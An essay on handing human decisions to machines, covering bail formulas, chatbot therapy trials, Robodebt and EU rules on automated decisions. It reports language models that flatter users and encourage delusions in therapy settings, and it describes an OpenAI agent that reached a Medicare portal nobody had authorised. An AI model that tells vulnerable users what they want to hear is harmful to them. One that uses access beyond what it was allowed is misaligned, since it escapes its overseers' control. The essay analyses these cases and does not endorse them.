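Dawes found that a formula's exact weights often make little difference to its predictions. But a court also has to decide how much one missed court date matters compared with one person jailed unnecessarily, and it can't work that out from past cases. In the New York simulation, the same program could reduce crime or reduce jailing, and an official would still have to choose one of these or something in between.

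Every bail judge already makes this trade-off, usually without stating it, and a strict judge makes it differently from a lenient one. A formula could improve on this because a legislature could publish it, and people who thought it jailed too many defendants could campaign to change a particular number. A program like COMPAS doesn't offer this benefit because its maker keeps the formula secret.

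Nobody can look up how a language model weighs the considerations in a decision. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice about whether to break a contract when a better opportunity came along and the other party could receive full compensation. When not instructed to act as an attorney, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Lawyers have argued about this question for decades, but a company that relies on AI advice could settle it for its own purposes by its choice of software.

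A model's consistency does not make it objective. GPT-5 had no noise on this question, but the two models disagreed almost as much as they could. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen criticize the related hope that judges can rely less on their own subjective choices by using language models as empirical evidence of what a legal text means. Someone still has to choose the model and word the question. If every court in a country used the same model, defendants would no longer depend on which judge they got, but a mistake in the model would affect all of them, and there would be no other judges' rulings to reveal it.

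### Accuracy and acceptable grounds

If a court has decided what to predict and how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other, comparing accuracy can settle whether a program or a judge does the job better. Experts are not entitled to ignore the result because their own judgment feels more careful. The evidence favors tested formulas for narrow predictions, such as who will return to court. It is much weaker for sentencing or deciding appeals, where the supposed measures of accuracy compare models with judges or legal rules.

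Accuracy cannot show that the court chose the right outcome to predict, or that the defendant should accept the grounds for its decision. Weizenbaum, who allowed that computers might reach "correct" decisions, could accept every figure in the New York study and still object. Posner ended his lecture with a similar point, saying that when a case could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can ..." He must have had a reason other than accuracy, since a coin is equally accurate whoever flips it.

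But Weizenbaum didn't consider that refusing the program could mean jailing more people. If the highest New York estimate is right, a court that now jails 1,000 people could jail 581 without more released defendants missing their court dates. Anyone who defends human judgment has to explain why a hearing before a person justifies jailing up to 419 more people. Defenders of the program also have to justify jailing some of the 581 whom a judge would have released.

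## Psychotherapy by machine

Psychotherapy was Weizenbaum's clearest example of a task that people should not give to computers, even if computers could do it well. His position is harder to defend here than in the case of bail, because a defendant can't refuse the court's decision, while a patient chooses her treatment and can stop if it does no good. If a program helps her as much as a therapist would, it isn't obvious that anyone has been wronged.

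### Colby's proposal

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, worked with Weizenbaum for a while before writing his own therapy program. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) proposed using such programs in hospitals that were short of therapists. In a passage reproduced by eMHIC, a digital mental health network, they estimated that one system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". The system would not replace the human therapist, because he would help to design and run it.

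McCorduck (2020) recalls in *The Promise of the Doctor Program* that a patient in a state hospital might then see a therapist once a month, with luck. Colby argued that a program the patient could use at any time would be better, whatever its faults. He added in 1967 that herding thousands of patients into these hospitals was already dehumanizing, and that computers might help undo some of the damage. Weizenbaum answered that people should listen to other people's troubles. Colby said that this was his point, because nobody was available to listen.

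McCorduck sided with Colby. She also suggests that Weizenbaum turned to moral arguments after failing to persuade people that Colby had copied ELIZA. She is not a neutral witness, because she and Weizenbaum later became enemies. Even if a grudge did motivate Weizenbaum, his moral arguments could still be sound.

### Two meanings of "cure"

In his review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy asked, in effect, what could be wrong with a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, which cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders. He compared therapy with surgery, where the surgeon has to regard his patient as an object while he is cutting but should remember that she is a whole person. Nobody, he argued, should ever encourage her to regard herself as an object. He feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces" this self-image,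 and he could not see how a treatment that did so could cure anyone in a reasonable sense of the word.

McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. So he didn't think that removing symptoms was enough either. But he treated the damage as a side effect, and doctors know how to look for side effects. He proposed debating, among other questions, whether it would be immoral to write a psychiatric program if its makers took medicine's usual precautions in testing its effectiveness and side effects. He thought that work on such a program was premature until people understood the mind better, and he wasn't defending any existing one.

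In McCarthy's sense, a treatment cures a patient if it removes her complaint without doing her serious harm. Weizenbaum thought that a cured patient must also be able to see herself as a whole person, and that other people had to help her do so. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* quotes his remark that people learn some things only from "having been treated as human beings by other human beings".

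Part of this disagreement is about facts, because McCarthy's tests could detect a bad self-image as another side effect. The rest is about whether the relationship with a therapist is a means to the result or part of the result. If it is a means, a program that gets the same result without it leaves out nothing that matters, but no program can produce a result that includes the relationship itself.

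Suppose the defendant from the bail case goes home and can't sleep. If this is because he naps all afternoon and watches the clock all night, a program that changes these habits cures him, and he loses nothing by never meeting a therapist. But perhaps he lies awake because he has never told anyone what his mother said before she died. He might type it all into a program and sleep well afterward, but he still wouldn't have told anyone.

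So the answer depends on what the patient wants, and can differ between two patients with the same symptom. Weizenbaum wrote as if all therapy were like the second case. He objected to every project that would have a computer take over a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". But therapists generally hope their patients will stop needing them, and many patients would happily take a pill if it worked as well. For these patients, the relationship is mostly a means of getting better, and McCarthy was right that someone should test whether a program can help them without it.

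### The Therabot trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies. The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants Therabot, a language model they had trained further on therapy dialogues written by experts, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for the first four weeks, and they could continue using it for another four.

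Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51 percent on average among people with depression who used the chatbot Therabot. Not all of that reduction can be attributed to Therabot, because people on the waiting list improved too. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's independent review of the trial, reports that after eight weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 had fallen by 7.9 points among users and 4.2 points in the waiting group. The difference of 3.7 points is the better estimate of Therabot's effect.

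In the review, the effect size after eight weeks was 0.79 for anxiety and 0.63 for worries about weight. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals typically vary, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

These are good results for a program, but all the participants knew whether they had received it, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist probably like the idea. About 60 percent had a college degree. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the benefits to those of the best outpatient therapy, but the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients.

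### Later trials and reviews

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy app with ordinary ChatGPT. The trial assigned 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, to use the app, ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbots did better than nothing, by 0.47 for the app and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good, but it found no sign that the therapeutic design helped. Only 39 percent of the app's users completed all their sessions, compared with 62 percent of ChatGPT's.

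Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. Cognitive behavioral therapy teaches patients to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do about them. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 on average and had almost no effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots used prepared replies, so they were closer to ELIZA than to a language model.

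If a program with prepared replies can relieve some depression, then relieving it doesn't always require a listener who understands. Critics therefore can't argue that machine therapy must fail because programs understand nothing. Nor is a patient's improvement evidence that the program understands something.

### When patients don't know who is writing

A six-arm trial came closer to testing whether the person matters. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave Swedish adults a nine-week online course. Some got written feedback about once a week from a human therapist, and others got it from a language model. A psychologist read the model's feedback before it was sent and never had to change it. Half of each group were told truthfully who had written their feedback, and half were told the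 opposite. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was put on a waiting list.

Neither the feedback's real author nor its supposed one had a detectable effect on symptoms or on how patients rated the relationship. Patients with AI feedback finished 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale of social anxiety than those with human feedback, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI feedback no worse than human feedback only if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points, which they couldn't do. They had stopped early with 263 of a planned 480 participants, and many of those never completed the final questionnaire.

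The deception only partly worked. Patients afterward rated their feedback on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those who had been told that a person wrote it gave an average rating of 46.5, and those told that it was AI gave 26.5. Since the first group already half suspected that the feedback came from AI, hardly any of them can have felt betrayed.

A bigger problem with using this trial to show that a machine can replace a therapist is that patients who got no feedback did about as well as those who got it. The exercises may have produced most of the improvement, though too few patients answered the final questionnaire to be sure. If so, human and AI feedback had similar results because neither added much. The relationship with a therapist may matter little, even as a means to recovery, when social anxiety is treated with a structured course.

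Before treatment, 74 percent of those who applied thought human feedback would be more credible. Of those who took part, 49 percent said they would prefer human feedback, 13 percent preferred AI and 37 percent had no preference. When the researchers offered at the end to reveal the author of the feedback, only about 20 percent wanted to know. Someone who had valued the feedback as a relationship with another person would presumably have wanted to know.

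Hlynsson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people rated replies to everyday mental health problems. When participants learned who had written each reply, they rated the human ones higher, while their ratings of the AI ones hardly changed. The human replies were otherwise no better, so participants seem to have valued knowing that a person had taken the trouble to write them.

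### What a bond with a program is

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between a patient and her therapist. *From Alliance to Nexus* describes its three parts as agreement on goals, agreement on tasks and an emotional bond. The alliance is one of the more reliable predictors of whether therapy works, and researchers usually measure it by asking the patient.

Patients report strong bonds with therapy chatbots. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* found that users of a chatbot called Clare formed a strong bond with it within three to five days, especially if they were lonely. It also cites a study of 36,070 users of Woebot, another therapy chatbot, whose average bond score was 3.8; scores of 3.45 or more count as high. Therabot's users reported an alliance about as strong as patients report with human therapists. They often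 wrote to it in the middle of the night, and Jacobson was surprised that they treated it almost like a friend.

Weizenbaum would have been less surprised. McCorduck describes how Andrei Yershov, an eminent Soviet computer scientist, tried Colby's program in the 1960s and was soon typing his worries about his wife and children, even though he knew it was a machine.

*A bridge, not a destination* raises the possibility that such a bond reflects what users project onto the program and is not mutual. How much this matters depends on whether the bond is a means or something the patient wants for itself. If it is a means, a projected bond may be enough, just as a toy bear may help a child fall asleep. If the patient wanted someone to know her, she can score high on the questionnaire even though no one does.

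A high score for the alliance between patient and therapist doesn't always mean that treatment is going well. A therapist sometimes has to challenge a patient, which may weaken the alliance for a while. A program that always agreed with the patient would avoid that strain and might therefore score higher.

### Unsafe replies

Some evidence supports this worry. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Chancellor and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and other language models against therapists' standards of good practice. The models' responses expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions. They also sometimes encouraged delusions, probably because the models tend to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). A therapist shouldn't, for example, help a man decode messages he thinks his neighbors are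 sending him through the radiator. Larger and newer models had the same faults.

Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so it can't show how often current ones make these mistakes. But Moore and colleagues also argue that a therapeutic alliance needs human characteristics such as an identity and something at stake. Better replies would not answer this argument. It is plausible if an alliance has to be mutual, but the Therabot results are evidence against it if an alliance is whatever the standard questionnaire measures.

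Therabot was safer than an unsupervised chatbot because staff read its conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. With 106 users sending an average of 260 messages each, that is roughly one intervention per thousand messages. Even at this low rate, one bad answer to a suicidal patient could be fatal, and staff read replies only after the patient had received them. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no such program was ready to work on its own.

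### What the laws forbid

Illinois passed the strictest of the early American laws on AI therapy in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to offer therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

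The Illinois act's stated purpose is to protect people who seek therapy from unqualified providers, which is an argument from safety. A legislature that cared only about safety could have let programs qualify by passing trials, as new drugs can, but the act contains no such route. It would ban even a program that had outperformed human therapists. Its effect is close to that of Weizenbaum's permanent ban, although it doesn't claim that therapy requires a person. The legislators may have thought that no program was ready, and they can amend the act if one is.

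The act also exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It may therefore not cover a general chatbot whose maker never mentions therapy, even if people use it only for that. If ChatGPT works about as well as a therapy app, the act restricts companies' advertising more than it limits what patients can do.

Other states made narrower rules. Utah allowed mental health chatbots in 2025 but required them to disclose that they aren't human, and limited what their makers could do with users' data. Nevada stopped companies from claiming that their AI could provide mental health care. California required the operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. These rules are about safety and honesty, and a program could meet all of them without a therapist's involvement.

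### Access and self-image

Colby's argument from scarcity is still strong. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that only 23 percent of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8 percent in poorer ones, get minimally adequate treatment. About three quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment, so the trial tested the program on many people of the kind Colby had in mind.

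If a patient would otherwise get no treatment, Weizenbaum has to show that the harm to her self-image is worse than staying depressed. He gave no evidence for this, and his "necessarily" is hard to believe. People have worked through self-help books for decades without concluding that they are objects. Unlike a book, a program responds to what the patient tells it, and she might infer that her grief is something a routine can process. But the reports from Therabot suggest that patients make the opposite mistake and treat the program as more like a person than it is.

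His worry is more convincing when applied to the people who decide which patients get a therapist. Suppose a health service offers therapists to patients who can pay and a chatbot to everyone else. A poor patient could reasonably conclude that the service doesn't think her troubles deserve anyone's time, even if the chatbot works. If the service hires fewer therapists because it has a chatbot, it will also worsen the shortage and create more patients for whom the chatbot is better than nothing. Colby's case is good when programs supplement therapists, but gets weaker the more a service uses programs to save on therapists' salaries.

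None of these trials set out to measure whether patients came to see themselves as objects, and the Therabot trial ended after eight weeks. A proper test would take years. A health service with long waiting lists could introduce a computer therapy program in randomly chosen districts and spend the same money on therapists in the others. Researchers would interview the patients regularly for about ten years. Raters who didn't know which treatment a patient had received would judge whether she talked about her feelings as faults to be repaired or as responses to her life. The researchers would also record whom she turned to in her next crisis and how she responded when a friend was in trouble. Because Weizenbaum expected harm to human culture as a whole, they should also interview people in each district who had never been patients.

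If Weizenbaum was right, patients treated by the program would come to see themselves more mechanically even when their symptoms had improved just as much. If ten years of interviews found no difference, there would be little reason to believe that machine therapy necessarily has this effect. Even so, the man who wanted to tell someone what his mother had said would not have told a person. The researchers could learn how many patients are like him by asking them all before treatment what they hope to get from it.

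## Reasons and responsibility when a machine decides

Suppose the bail program jails the defendant and he asks why. A clerk can tell him that he scored 41 points and that the court jails everyone above 40. That explains how the program got its result, but the clerk can't tell him why missing a court date should put him in jail when he spent that day with his dying mother. A judge who jailed him would have to give a reason that he could dispute, and a higher court could overrule her if that reason made no sense.

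An automated decision is one that a program makes about a person, or shapes so much that human involvement changes little. Some critics argue that a decision about a person must come from someone who can give reasons for it and be held to them. This argument would apply even to a program that made fewer mistakes than any judge.

### Acting for reasons

The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin calls his version of the argument digital humanism. In *Digital Humanism*, an interview published by the Bavarian research institute bidt, he centers it on "human authorship", meaning that each person is the author of their own life and is therefore free and responsible. In a later text for bidt, he writes that people differ from other creatures in being able to be affected by reasons, while many other creatures also feel fear and pleasure. So he doesn't think feelings make someone a responsible agent.

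Suppose the judge means to jail the defendant but changes her mind after reading a letter from the hospital. The letter gave her a reason. A blow to the head might also have changed her mind, but she couldn't have cited it in her ruling. In *The World as the Perfect Machine Universe*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) define human reason as the ability to be guided by reasons. They add that humanists accept that any of their beliefs could turn out to be false. An appeal is worth making because someone who decided for a reason, and accepts that she could be wrong, can be shown a better one.

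Klaus Staudacher, who gave the interview with Nida-Rümelin, says that machines don't decide anything. He argues that the result of a real decision isn't known in advance, because otherwise there would be nothing to decide. Saying that a spam filter "decided" an email was spam is a metaphor, because people had already fixed the criteria by programming and training the filter.

Whether the result is known in advance is a poor test of whether someone decides. The judge still decides to release the defendant even if her colleagues may know that she will. Staudacher's point about criteria is better. Whoever set the threshold at 40 points had in effect decided to jail the defendant months before he came to court, without knowing anything about his mother. But this point fits a scoring program better than a language model, because the model's developers never chose how it should treat missed court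 dates.

A functionalist would object that a program can be guided by reasons too. If it recommends release when given the hospital letter, but not when given an equally long letter about the weather, it seems to respond to the same reason as the judge. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject as crude materialism the view that human thought and computing are basically alike. But they also argue that finding brain activity behind a decision doesn't show that the brain made it instead of the person. A defender of the program could say the same about the arithmetic behind its recommendation.

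The stronger part of the argument is that a judge can be held to her reasons. If she releases this defendant because of the deathbed, the next defendant's lawyer can ask her to do the same for his client. She has to explain any difference, and if she keeps giving bad explanations, she may lose her reputation or her job. A language model can also write an explanation, but nothing happens to it if the explanation is false, and it may give a different one tomorrow.

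### The Vatican on responsibility

The Catholic Church makes a similar argument in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. It holds that a human, unlike a machine, is "truly a moral agent", who decides freely and accepts the consequences. The argument is partly religious, because the note connects human intelligence and dignity with being created in the image of God.

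Its practical conclusions don't require faith. Humans who make decisions using AI should have ultimate responsibility for them, and someone should be accountable at each stage. People who use AI for a task and follow its results remain responsible for the power they have delegated. Companies and other legal entities must also remain accountable.

The Vatican's note quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a "technical choice" while human beings are capable of deciding in their hearts. Weizenbaum made nearly the same distinction with the words reversed, holding that computers decide and people choose. Like him, the Vatican is somewhat ambiguous about how long the difference will last. It writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, but it does not qualify its claim about moral agents in this way.

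Under these principles, people remain responsible for the power they delegate, so a court may use a bail program as long as it accepts responsibility for everyone the program jails. The note says responsibility requires more than paying for mistakes. It includes caring for others as well as accounting for results, so a court that wrongly jails a man and later compensates him has met only part of its responsibility.

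The Church has since addressed the subject in a more authoritative form, the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labor, which suggests that he sees a parallel between AI and the upheavals of industrialization.

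### Whether an institution can answer for its tools

Institutions already make many decisions that no individual has considered. A tax office calculates millions of assessments from a table, and taxpayers don't feel wronged by the lack of individual attention. If an assessment is wrong, the taxpayer complains, an official checks it and the office corrects it. Similarly, a hospital is responsible for a faulty scanner, even though the scanner can't explain its results.

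Human officials don't always know the reasons for their decisions either. A passport clerk who rejects an unsigned form may not know why the law requires a signature. The applicant can still challenge the requirement, because a legislature adopted it and can defend or repeal it.

This reply shows that whatever makes a decision doesn't also have to justify it. But someone must be able to justify it, and the person affected must be able to reach them. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed to meet these requirements for more than four years.

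### How Robodebt invented income

According to Mortgage Business, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, claiming that they had been overpaid welfare benefits. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that the scheme was not technically AI. A clerk could have done its central calculation by hand.

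A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former judge, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how the calculation worked. The law based benefits on what a recipient actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer reported for a longer period, which could be a whole financial year. The welfare department's system compared this total with what the recipient had declared, and she had to explain any discrepancy online. If she didn't reply, or simply agreed with the total, the system generally divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. The system recorded a debt for each fortnight in which this average was more than she could earn without losing benefit.

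Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year. She then loses her job, earns nothing in the other 13 fortnights, and correctly reports this when she claims benefits. Her employer gives the tax office only the annual total.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

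The annual total is right in both rows, but averaging has moved A$13,000 of her wages into the months when she had none. In a simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$450, so the system calculates that she was overpaid by that amount in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. With the 10 percent penalty that the scheme could add, her bill is A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

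If her employer had reported that she worked only in the first half of the year, the same division would have given the correct A$2,000 for each of those fortnights and produced no debt. But uneven incomes like hers were normal. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University analyzed official data for the Commission and found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter. He writes in Austaxpolicy that the government had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs.

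### Who or what was at fault

The machine did the division correctly. It had faults, such as deleting income that people had declared and counting some earnings twice when employers' names didn't match, but the main problem was the rule. A person applying it would have invented the same income. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. The lawyer whom IDM quotes summarizes the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The manual version had a human in the loop, but that didn't help people whose income was wrong under the rule.

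Officials chose the rule even though lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the plan would need new legislation. But by 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income wouldn't change. The Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the problem had gone away.

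These ministers and officials were responsible for what they did because they could all weigh reasons, but that ability didn't make them decide well, which is awkward for digital humanism. They gave heavy weight to saving money, and the package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The scheme also made it hard to object. Previously, a compliance officer would look through the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year this way. Robodebt's first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and recipients now had to disprove them, sometimes five years later, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. To force people to respond online, staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters. The letters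 also did not explain the basis of the debts, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out, so recipients could hardly tell whether the debts were wrong.

Even so, some objections reached people who understood them. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. A tribunal could cancel one woman's debt while the department applied the same rule to everyone else. Such hearings protect only the people who ask for them, unless someone who controls the rule has to respond to the results.

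The main fault was the rule, since the same computers would have done far less harm with a lawful one. The rule survived for years because the people affected had no effective hearing. Automation mattered mostly because it made each additional debt so cheap to raise that the department had little reason to limit itself to suspicious files.

### Answering late

In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the Commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The Federal Court had already found it unlawful in late 2019. According to an overview by APRA (2024), the Australian financial regulator, the government then settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized in June 2020.

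Robodebt shows that Weizenbaum went too far in 1972 when he claimed, in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, that "what the machine says" leaves "no question of justice". A court could compare the averaging formula with the words of the Social Security Act, and the government had to answer for the difference. Both would have been harder with a program whose criteria nobody could state.

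But the government answered only after pursuing people for years. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. An institution can refund money later, but people need it to listen before its mistake harms them. Institutions can answer for their tools, but that claim leaves out when they do so and what it takes to make them.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to a review. It also recommends that departments explain the process in plain language and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that a separate body audit such systems. None of these recommendations requires a person to make every decision. The government accepted them at least in principle, though iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making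 laws* reports that it promised only to consider the legal framework and the audit body.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side, and contest the result.

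The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

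In February 2025 the same court ruled on what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, though saying how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that against her right to know.

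An explanation of this kind would have exposed the error in the Robodebt example. The woman would have known at once what was wrong if the letter had told her that she would owe nothing had she stopped working in the middle of the year. But such an explanation doesn't always give a reason in Nida-Rümelin's sense. A man may learn that he would have got a loan if he lived at a different address, without learning why his address should count against him.

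Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit, public benefits and courts, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for most uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

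California's 2026 law on firing addresses employers that let AI alone make the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. A rule against decisions by AI alone has the same weakness as a rule that uses the word "solely", because an employer can comply by having a manager sign the letter. The Illinois therapy act instead reserves the task for licensed people. The effect of most of these laws therefore depends heavily on what the person who signs actually does.

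### Whether reviewers correct mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from earlier experiments that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies do harm, because a government can justify using a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official has the last word.

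Later experiments mostly support him. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80 percent of the radiologists' answers were right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

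The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one that was fair. A law that relies on reviewers to catch discrimination therefore has to do more than require human review. A reviewer sees one file at a time, and discrimination may be visible only across hundreds.

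Reviewers can still be useful under some conditions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to improve on both. This fits the finding that most bail judges who overrode an algorithm made things worse, while a minority improved on it.

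These experiments are about correcting errors, but someone could also want a human decision-maker so that a person answers for the result. A reviewer who approves whatever she gets can't do that either. If the defendant asks her why he is in jail, she can only say that the program recommended it. She may also take the blame for something she couldn't have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

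The Vatican's principle that users are responsible for the power they delegate is fair only to users who had some power. An employee who must clear 200 files a day and needs her manager's permission to disagree with the computer has very little, while the manager who set the quota has more. Green would instead put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it.

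### When nobody decided

People wrote Robodebt's rule, and the Commission could question them. An AI agent that chooses its own steps may do something that nobody ordered or imagined. In October 2026, OpenAI testified in Australia about one of its agents, which had gained access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. The company had to answer for this even though no person had decided that the agent should do it.

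Staudacher's idea that people have already made the decision when they set the criteria doesn't fit this case very well. Nobody at OpenAI had to choose a rule under which the agent would enter the portal. But the company chose to build the agent, let it use tools, and rely on particular safeguards. It can answer for those choices much as a dog's owner answers for leaving the gate open, even though he never decided that the dog should bite the mailman.

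After an accident, this may be all that anyone needs. The people whose records a portal holds want to know what happened, whether the agent saw anything private, and how the company will prevent it from happening again. They don't need the agent's reasons. But if a parole board rejected a prisoner's application and told him that it accepted full responsibility for whatever its program did, he still wouldn't know why he had to stay in prison.

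### Which decisions to reserve for people

A machine that can't give reasons may still be fit for some tasks, so people who make this argument need a way to identify the decisions that humans should keep. One test is whether the person affected can refuse the decision or go elsewhere. Another is whether anything she says could change what the right decision is. It also matters whether anyone can discover and undo a mistake, and whether a lawful rule already settles how to weigh the considerations.

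| Test | Parole | Loan | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person refuse or go elsewhere? | No | Usually | Yes |
| Could what she says change the right decision? | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Can someone find and undo a mistake? | Often not | Usually, at some cost | Usually |
| Does a rule settle the weights? | No | Largely | Largely |

No single test is enough to show whether a human should make a decision. The case for one is strongest where the state has power over someone and no rule settles what it should do. A driver can't refuse a speeding fine, but the law fixes the limit and the amount, so a camera can issue it as long as a person will listen if he says he had already sold the car.

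Parole is such a case. The prisoner can't apply to another board. What he says about his crime and his plans may matter, and someone has to weigh his freedom against the risk to other people. As with bail, a wrong refusal may never come to light, and nobody can give him back the years. A board could still use a tested formula to estimate the risk, since formulas tend to do that better than people. But a person should hear him, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and give written reasons that he can challenge on appeal. This may make the decisions less accurate, and the hearing would be pointless if the board followed the score every time.

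A lender usually has a narrower question to answer, whether the applicant will repay the loan. A program can answer that, and an applicant it turns down can try another bank. She needs an explanation, a way to correct her data, and an employee with the authority to change the result. But if every bank relies on the same agency's score, she can no longer go elsewhere, and one mistake can keep her from renting a home or starting a business. The case for a human decision is then much stronger, even though the calculation hasn't changed.

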